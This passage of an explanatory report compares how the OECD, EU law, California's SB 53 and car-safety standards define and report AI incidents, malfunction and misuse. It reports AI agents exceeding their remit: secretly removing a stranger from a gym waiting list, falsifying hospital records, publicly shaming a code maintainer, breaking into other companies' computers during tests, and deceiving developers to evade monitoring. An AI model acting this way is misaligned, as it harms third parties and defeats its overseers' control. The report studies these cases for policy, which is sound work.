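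| AI incident | Actual harm of a listed kind | A patient takes the wrong dose and is sick for a day |
| Serious AI incident | Death, or serious harm of a listed kind; for infrastructure, the disruption must also be irreversible | A patient takes the wrong dose and dies |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope | Hospitals across a country give the same wrong dose and run out of intensive care beds |

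The definition of a serious incident follows the one in the draft EU AI Act, but Perset and Aranda let each country decide how serious an event must be. Several small incidents can also add up to a serious one.

### Reporting a death before anyone knows the cause

Suppose a patient has died and the hospital doesn't yet know whether the AI model made a mistake, an intruder altered its dosing table, or the hospital ignored the maker's warning against clinical use. Under the OECD definition, the death is a serious AI incident in all three cases. The hospital can therefore report it on the first day without accusing anyone of a crime or admitting negligence.

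The hospital still has to connect the death to the chatbot. A patient who needs a heart drug may die from the heart disease itself, and the definition does not say how strong the evidence of a link must be. The hospital does not have to show intent, but causation can be just as hard to show in medicine.

The single definition also makes the totals harder to use. If a country records 50 deaths in a year, its government cannot tell from that number whether to spend money on testing models, securing computers or training staff. To decide, it needs reports that include information about causes.

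### What the common reporting form asks

The OECD's standard form for reporting AI incidents has 29 fields. To design it, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD website on product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that supplied missing details.

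Only seven fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it are all optional. This makes sense for a form anyone can fill in, since a patient may not know which model the hospital uses. But a regulator cannot warn other hospitals about a faulty product if the person reporting doesn't name it. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more fields mandatory.

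The main field about cause covers the system's relation to the incident. It has six answers besides "other", and a reporter can choose more than one. Three describe direct involvement: the system was the main cause, contributed, or failed to act, as when a fraud detector misses suspicious payments. The indirect answers are human error, failure to comply with the law, and "overreliance and intentional misuse".

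This last answer covers both excessive trust in a system and malicious use of it. Perset and colleagues' examples are a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. Anyone counting the answers would have to read the written explanations to tell the two apart. In an optional field, respondents can say whether the incident involved using the system in an "unintended/wrongful way", but that too could mean an honest mistake or a crime, so the form records intent less precisely than causes.

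The form also has no obvious place for misalignment. It describes a direct cause as a "malfunction or erroneous output". The agent that shortened a hospital's waiting list by falsifying records caused the harm directly, but it made the edits it set out to make. The case fits the form's description only if "malfunction" includes pursuing the wrong goal. An optional field on how much the system could do without human approval would at least help researchers find such cases.

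Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test the form, but named none that had agreed to use it. As of October 2026, no government appears to have officially adopted it, and the OECD's *AI Incidents* page describes the work on definitions and reporting as still under way. In July 2025, more than a year after the OECD definition came out, there was still no consensus on what an AI "incident" is, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

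### What news reports leave out

The main records of AI incidents currently come from journalism. The OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor collects events from news outlets and uses AI to explain why each one qualifies. Its entries show how much the definition covers. They include people cheating in exams with AI in their smart glasses, criminals using fake video calls to steal cryptocurrency, and the British bank Barclays cutting its workforce by 5% as AI made some of its work more efficient.

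The first two of these events are misuse, and the International AI Safety Report would probably class the third, the job cuts, as a systemic risk. None of the three is a malfunction. Perset and colleagues list harm type, severity, industry and affected groups among the characteristics the monitor records, but they do not list intent. The number of incidents in the monitor is therefore a poor measure of how often AI systems fail.

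The AI Incident Database, the non-profit collection that Hoffmann used for her classification, had numbered its incidents up to 1,697 by 21 September 2026. Incident 1,697 was also a case of misuse, in which a former police officer in California reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners.

The database has been growing faster, but this does not mean that AI is causing harm more often. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the editors added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026. They added 109 in the next three months and, judging by the numbering, about 230 more by late September. Many of the additions are older events that the editors had missed. In the spring, for instance, Atherton was searching news sources in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe. The following roundup (AI Incident Database, 2026) included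 a cluster of reports from Kosovo and warned that such clusters partly reflect what the editors had been researching.

The best available breakdown of incidents by intent is Hoffmann's random sample, in which AI failures were the most common mechanism. Automation could extend this kind of work to the whole database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the database's reports, and a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. But even a perfect classifier could not identify a motive that the journalist had not discovered.

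Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that journalists prefer to cover events that are new, emotive or deadly, so a coding agent that ignores an instruction and deletes some files will rarely make the news. Reports can also take weeks or months to enter a database, which is too slow to help in an emergency.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

Shaffer Shane and colleagues work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. They look for incidents on the social network X, where people post screenshots and links showing what their AI systems did.

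The Observatory had recorded 1,664 incidents in 2026 as of its 28 August report, including 158 in June and 306 in July, according to the Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (IT之家, 2026).

The Observatory uses "loss of control" much more loosely than the International AI Safety Report does. It counts cases with clear evidence suggesting *scheming* or related behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned can count as related, so the count may include an agent that openly disobeys its user.

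Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that OpenClaw, a personal AI agent belonging to a gym member in Australia, apparently removed another person from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place. It did this without its user's knowledge, and later apologised but could not restore the other person's position. This is a clear example of misalignment, but losing a place in a gym class hardly fits any of the OECD's listed harms. If a chatbot makes an honest mistake about a dose and someone dies, that is a serious incident under the OECD definition, but the Observatory would not count it.

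To find incidents, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts that mentioned AI, included a screenshot or a link to a conversation, and used words suggesting scheming or alarm. The search returned about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest out of 9 for evidence of scheming. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

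Most of these incidents were near the threshold, with 516 scoring 5. A post with that score contains a transcript or screenshot in which scheming looks more plausible than an ordinary error, but the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which contained no explicit request for anything like this.

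The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also rated. Claude agreed with the experts' joint score slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other. This supports the scoring but does not show that the posts were genuine, since Claude and the experts saw the same screenshots. Users can fake a screenshot, exaggerate what happened or leave out the instruction that provoked the behaviour. The researchers told Claude to penalise doubtful posts, but they accept that some false reports may remain. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Such reports can alert a regulator to a problem even if the regulator cannot verify every one.

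### Why more reports need not mean more failures

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that monthly incidents rose from 65 at the start of their study to 319 at the end, a 4.9-fold increase. They also checked whether people were simply talking more about the subject. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold. This is fairly good evidence that the rise in incidents was not just a result of more discussion.

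But a failure rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks that people gave to AI agents, and posts on X do not provide one. If people used agents five times as much and the agents misbehaved equally often per task, the number of incidents would grow about fivefold. The rate could fall while the count rose. The comparison with other posts does not solve this problem, because one developer can start running dozens of agents without posting more often.

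July's total was almost double June's but slightly below the 319 incidents recorded in the 32 days to 12 March. If the Observatory's method has stayed the same, the count fell sharply by June and then recovered. News that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July may have contributed to the recovery by making users more likely to recognise and post similar behaviour.

The Observatory believes its figures are too low, and it is probably right. As Eastern Eye explains, someone has to notice an incident, recognise that it matters and post about it. Most of the people who posted this year were software developers, so the data are of little use for judging agents in hospitals or banks, where staff may be unable to publish what they see. The method is also weakest for the most worrying cases, because users cannot post about behaviour that an AI system has successfully hidden from them.

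These records are better evidence that a kind of failure exists than of how common it is. Before the Observatory, most evidence of scheming came from experiments, and critics could object that researchers had set up artificial situations to provoke it. A few hundred reports from ordinary use, though imperfect, weaken that objection.

### How experts ranked malfunction against misuse

Records of past incidents cannot show how likely a catastrophe is, so governments also rely on expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

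The experts considered 24 risks from the MIT repository. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that might occur over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

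Without new safeguards, the five most severe risks on average were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Weapons and cyberattacks are misuse, while false information, which the study defines as something AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, is a reliability failure. Misaligned goals and a general lack of capability or robustness were not in the top five.

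However, the gap between misuse and misalignment was fairly small. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards and 12% with them. They gave misaligned goals about 17% and 9%. Average severity scores were even closer, and the first and fifth risks differed by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

The top-ranked risk, dangerous capabilities, also combines misuse and malfunction. Saeri and colleagues define it as abilities such as deception, cyberattack and self-copying that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or technical failure. An expert worried about an AI agent that breaks into computers on its own could express that worry under this heading instead of under misalignment. The ranking therefore does not show whether experts fear misuse more than malfunction.

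Different people also rated different risks. Of the 272 participants, 125 claimed expertise in misaligned goals and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and people may overestimate the dangers they study. In a separate question, every expert chose three top concerns from the whole list, which avoided this problem. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, and misaligned goals were again outside the top five.

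The survey's probabilities deserve more caution than its ranking of the risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that their participants were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. In earlier studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. The experts might rank misaligned goals higher today, because the survey ended in November 2025, before AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies.

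## EU law: reporting duties and liability for defective AI

The OECD definition creates no duty to report, but the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, contains a similar definition and requires companies to report certain harms to the authorities. A separate EU law on defective products lets injured people claim compensation. Both laws mention malfunctions, but a company's responsibility often depends more on which uses of its product it should have foreseen.

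### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. It defines a *serious incident* as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that results, directly or indirectly, in any of these harms:

- Death or serious harm to a person's health.
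- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

Any one of these harms is enough, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the list does not rank them.

The Act defines neither "incident" nor "malfunctioning". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), companies have widely criticised the definition's vagueness, which makes it hard for them to plan how to respond. The European Commission tried to clarify the terms in draft guidance in September 2025, but does not appear to have published a final version.

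The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a malfunction as either any function of the system "not performing as intended" or a failure to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

The draft's examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. It lists single misclassifications separately from drops in accuracy, so a provider could not avoid reporting a fatal error by showing that its system is right 99% of the time. "Unexpected system behaviour" would probably also cover misalignment, such as an agent falsifying hospital records to shorten a waiting list.

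The European Commission adds that companies should not treat "incident" and "malfunctioning" as strictly separate. To decide what caused the harm, the draft uses a "but for" test, under which the malfunction is a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and the doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

Under the draft guidance, a direct or indirect cause counts only if people were using the system for its intended purpose or misusing it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Harm from users' "unexpected errors" does not count. The OECD definition has no such limit, so it covers harm that results when a hospital ignores a chatbot maker's warning against clinical use. The draft guidance covers that harm only if the maker should have expected hospitals to ignore the warning.

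The draft does not discuss intruders who tamper with a system. However, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists vulnerability to attack among the risks "inherent to AI systems", along with bias, inaccuracy and unpredictable behaviour. An attack that exploits a weakness in the system itself would therefore probably count, even though the attacker meant to cause harm.

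### How quickly companies must report

Article 73 applies to providers of *high-risk* AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and certain systems in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Providers must report an incident immediately, and no later than a deadline that runs from the day they become aware of it.

| Type of incident | Latest deadline | Example or explanation in the draft guidance |
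|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The permanent loss of patient or financial records |
| A serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" | 2 days | Unlawful harm to shared interests, such as public health, in several EU countries |
| Death | 10 days | A patient dies after an AI system contributes to a wrong treatment |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | An illness that requires a hospital stay |
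| Breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | A recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | Damage that leaves property unfit for its purpose |

A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. In the draft guidance, such alterations include software updates and changes to log files. The organisation using the system, called the *deployer* in the Act, must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. The national authority must act within seven days of receiving the report.

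The draft narrows the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. Article 3(49) does not require these breaches to be serious, but the Commission would have companies report only those that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. It fears that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. As a result, a company might not report the first few unfair rejections by a hiring tool, even though these could be the earliest sign of a pattern.

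Other laws also remove many incidents from Article 73. A chatbot sold for working out drug doses is probably a medical device. Deaths it causes fall under the EU's medical device rules, and under the AI Act the company reports only breaches of fundamental rights. If the company instead sells a general chatbot and warns against clinical use, the chatbot may not be high-risk. A hospital that uses such a chatbot for a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider, but otherwise nobody has to report the death under Article 73. Anyone using AI Act reports to count deaths from medical AI would therefore miss many of them.

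The draft is less clear about infrastructure. One passage treats a severe and irreversible disruption as reportable under the AI Act even if the operator has already reported it under cybersecurity law. A later passage requires only fundamental rights reports for AI systems used in power, water and traffic, because other laws already require operators to report disruptions. On that reading, the Act would require a report if a system systematically cut power to poor districts, but not if it blacked out a city.

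### When the reporting duty starts

The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to begin on 2 August 2026, and a website that reproduces the Act still gives that date (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*). The Omnibus left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until they start, Article 73 is formally in force but applies to almost no one.

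EU lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models, instead of to a national authority. This should help the Office notice when one model causes similar failures in several countries.

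### Misuse that a provider should expect

The Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition does not depend on the user's motives, so it can cover mistaken use by a tired nurse as well as deliberate misuse by a criminal.

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose also depends on sales materials and other statements by the provider, so a warning in small print cannot settle it alone. If a chatbot's instructions forbid medical use but its advertisements show a nurse asking it about a dose, the provider would struggle to argue that clinical use was outside the intended purpose, let alone unforeseeable.

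*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of high-risk systems will have to estimate and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse. The provider of the dosing chatbot might block answers about dangerous drugs or require a pharmacist's approval. What counts as foreseeable will also change over time. Once the provider knows that dozens of hospitals ignore its warning, it can hardly argue that it could not foresee another hospital doing the same.

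The Omnibus applies the same idea to malicious users. From 2 December 2026, companies may not market AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against them. Providers must also plan for users who get round the safeguards without significant technical modification.

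A man who uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a colleague has misused it. The Omnibus also bans such use, but only by deployers, and under the Act, people who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers. If he acted privately, only other laws, such as criminal law, could apply to him. But the provider has broken the AI Act if it left out reasonable safeguards. Hoffmann's classification would count this incident as AI misuse because only the user intended harm. EU law makes the provider partly responsible without treating the incident as a malfunction.

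This seems right where the provider can easily prevent the harm and the victim cannot. But it also gives providers a reason to block legitimate uses, such as in medicine. The Omnibus partly addresses this by requiring only safeguards that are reasonable for the particular system and by exempting some medical images.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act sets the strictest duties for general-purpose AI. They apply to models with *systemic risk*, which in EU law means large-scale risk from the most capable models. This includes loss of control, which the International AI Safety Report classes as a malfunction.

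Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Act says little about how to do this, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

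The Code requires signatories to assess four risks in every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three mainly concern what people might do with a model, though an AI agent could also attack computers without being told to. The fourth is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is broader than the International AI Safety Report's, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

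For each of the four risks, signatories must evaluate the model, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and add safeguards or withhold the model if the risk is too high. A company therefore cannot justify a release by showing only that the model would not help terrorists. It must also consider how the model itself tends to behave. The relevant tendencies listed in the Code include a model's resistance to having its goals changed, as well as ordinary failures such as hallucination, bias and unreliable performance. These failures matter under the Code when they could contribute to large-scale harm.

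A company must also decide who inside it is responsible for managing these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The people in these roles must have enough money, staff, information and computing power. Dividing responsibility this way could help with the problem in the Uber crash, where engineers under commercial pressure switched off a safety feature, but only if the people responsible for assurance can resist the same pressure.

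The Code's deadlines for a first report largely match Article 73: two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other listed harms. It adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to an outside computer. Signatories must update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

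### Whether the duty covers accidents in testing

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies had told the European Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Hennis (2026) writes in a consultancy's blog post, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, that OpenAI also filed a serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required.

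The text of the Act gives at least two reasons for doubt. A break-in is not one of the harms listed in Article 3(49), so it counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of them, such as serious harm to property. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test when an agent escapes from it.

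Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, reads the Act more broadly. Arab48 reported her as saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and give the EU enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. Her reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a company tests its most capable models before selling them. But a company facing a fine could cite the wording of the exclusion, and a court might have to decide.

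The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). In late August, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures. By October it was reviewing the replies and had not accused any of the companies of a violation.

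The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel for people who work with these companies. It could matter a great deal for loss of control because, while a hospital patient may notice a wrong dose, often only the developer's staff will know that a model has tried to evade their monitoring.

### What makes software defective

Reporting helps authorities prevent further accidents but does not compensate victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets injured people claim compensation without proving that a company was careless. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Older products remain under the previous directive, from 1985.

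The new directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for the product.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A chatbot could therefore meet its specification and work exactly as its developer intended, yet still be defective because its design was unsafe. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use and the people it is for. Foreseeable use can include some misuse, such as mistakes by a user who loses concentration.

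Floridi and colleagues' account of malfunction raised the question of whether an AI model becomes defective once a competitor sells a safer one. Under the directive, a better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective, so developers do not have to match every rival's latest model. But the level of safety that people are entitled to expect can rise as safer models become normal.

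Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. This was a problem for systems that keep learning, such as a chatbot that learns from nurses' feedback and starts giving dangerous doses after six months. Courts must now consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A manufacturer that still controls the software is also responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

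### A claim over a fatal dose

Suppose a company starts selling a dosing chatbot to hospitals in March 2027. A nurse asks it about a heart drug, and it recommends ten times the safe dose. The patient dies, and his daughter sues the company.

The daughter has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that her father suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The harm is clear, and the hospital's records show the answer the nurse received. But she does not know how the model works or how the company tested it.

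Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results on dosing questions. The court must protect the company's trade secrets when it does so. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.

She might not need that presumption, because the court must also presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use. One example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A tenfold overdose from a product sold for calculating doses looks similar, but a dose 10% too high might not.

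A defect is also presumed if the chatbot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. The AI Act's high-risk rules could help her, but the Omnibus has delayed them, so they will not yet apply to medical devices in 2027. The existing medical device rules may serve instead.

If the case is still too technical, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both. The daughter would have to show that what she wants presumed is at least likely and is excessively difficult to prove. She would not have to explain the model's inner workings to show the difficulty.

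She still needs to show that the overdose caused her father's death, since he already had heart disease. If she has established the defect, and such a defect typically causes this kind of death, the court presumes that the defect caused it. The company can rebut this presumption, for example with a blood test showing that the drug never reached a dangerous level.

The company might reply that its chatbot answers 99% of dosing questions correctly. This is relevant to how safe people can expect it to be, but it does not explain why the chatbot had no safeguard against a plainly fatal answer. The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Some countries may exclude this defence, and it would probably fail anyway because invented answers are a well-known weakness of language models.

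The chatbot company could also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The company could argue that the chatbot's wrong dose is also just bad advice. The daughter would reply that she is suing over the software that produced the dose. Her argument seems stronger, because the new directive expressly covers AI systems and many of them only produce information. The courts have not yet settled the point.

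If the hospital also carelessly failed to have a pharmacist check the dose, the company's liability to the daughter stays the same, though the company may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital. The same applies if an intruder exploited a security weakness that made the chatbot defective. If the intruder instead altered the dose in the hospital's separate records, the chatbot may not have been defective.

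### The liability law that the EU abandoned

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability, and only individuals can claim compensation. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would therefore have to rely on other laws, as would a company whose computers an AI agent has broken into.

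In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped with some of these claims. Unlike the product rules, it required claimants to show that someone was at fault, for instance by breaching a duty under the AI Act. Courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal covered any harm for which national law allows compensation, which could include discrimination.

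In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the European Parliament and national governments. The announcement came in the same week as an AI summit in Paris where US Vice-President JD Vance attacked European regulation, and some critics suspected that the Commission was giving in to pressure. The Commission completed the withdrawal that October.

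Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty and a "Wild West" that would benefit large technology companies. Consumer groups also objected, because victims would face up to 27 sets of national rules on fault. Technology trade associations had argued that a second directive was unnecessary because the AI Act and the new product rules already covered the subject.

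The industry's argument is fairly strong for physical injuries, where the daughter in the example would usually prefer the product rules because they don't require her to prove fault. It is much weaker for discrimination and financial loss, which those rules don't cover. This gap is especially troubling if liability should come before technical fixes, since a company has less reason to prevent harms it is unlikely to pay for.

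### California's alternative definition

California took a narrower approach in SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models that came into force in January 2026. Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

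The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
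- A model deceives its developer in order to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The last kind of incident is unusual because nobody has to be harmed first. Under Article 3(49), a model that secretly disables its monitoring has not caused a serious incident unless one of the listed harms follows. In California, the developer may have to report the deception itself, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

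In other ways California's law covers less. If a patient died because a chatbot gave the wrong dose, the death would not normally count as a critical safety incident, because nobody lost control of the chatbot and the harm is too small to be catastrophic. The clause on loss of control requires death or injury, so it would not make a developer report an AI agent that escaped and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone. The EU's Code, by contrast, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

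## Automated driving: international rules for a machine that fails on the road

The European Commission reads "malfunctioning" in the AI Act to cover both a system that breaks and one that works as built but isn't good enough. Carmakers have a separate standard for each problem and a third for deliberate attacks. These voluntary standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes one of them jointly with SAE International, an engineers' association.

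### A standard for each kind of failure

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Suppose a chip in the brake controller fails, or the controller's software has a bug, and the car brakes hard on a busy motorway. Engineers rate this hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The ratings determine a level from A to D. At level D, the target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of operation. Bugs do not occur at random, so the manufacturer must also show that it has tested the software against every safety requirement. Manufacturers typically guard against faults with duplicate parts and with monitors that detect a fault and put the car into a safe state.

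ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a car in which nothing has broken. Its central idea is *functional insufficiency*, where a system works as built but was not built well enough for the situation. The specification may have left something out, such as a horse on the road, or a component may perform too poorly, such as a camera facing a low sun. Calculating how often parts fail doesn't reveal these problems, so engineers use analysis, simulation and test drives to look for situations in which the car does the wrong thing. They can then improve the sensors or software, or restrict where the car may drive itself. They must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations they have not discovered.

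ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver watching a film when they should be supervising the car, but not deliberate tampering. The remedy for such misuse might be a camera that checks where the driver is looking. EU law uses a similar concept of foreseeable misuse.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. Engineers work out what an attacker could damage, by what route, and how difficult the attack would be. Their tests include attempts to break into the car's systems. Remedies include encryption and checks on who is sending a command. The manufacturer must also keep looking for new weaknesses after the car is on sale, because attackers, unlike worn parts, adapt to the car's defences.

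AI policy usually groups the problems covered by ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 together as malfunction. The difference between them would matter to a hospital whose chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose. If the model correctly calculated 0.5 milligrams and a display bug dropped the decimal point, a programmer could find and fix the bug. If the model generated the wrong dose itself, there may be no bug to find, and the developer would have to improve the model or stop it from answering such questions.

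### Six seconds in Tempe

The Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

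The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when it detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk and Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
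| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
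| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The system predicted an object's path from its type and past positions, but it discarded the past positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane, while she walked steadily towards the car's lane.

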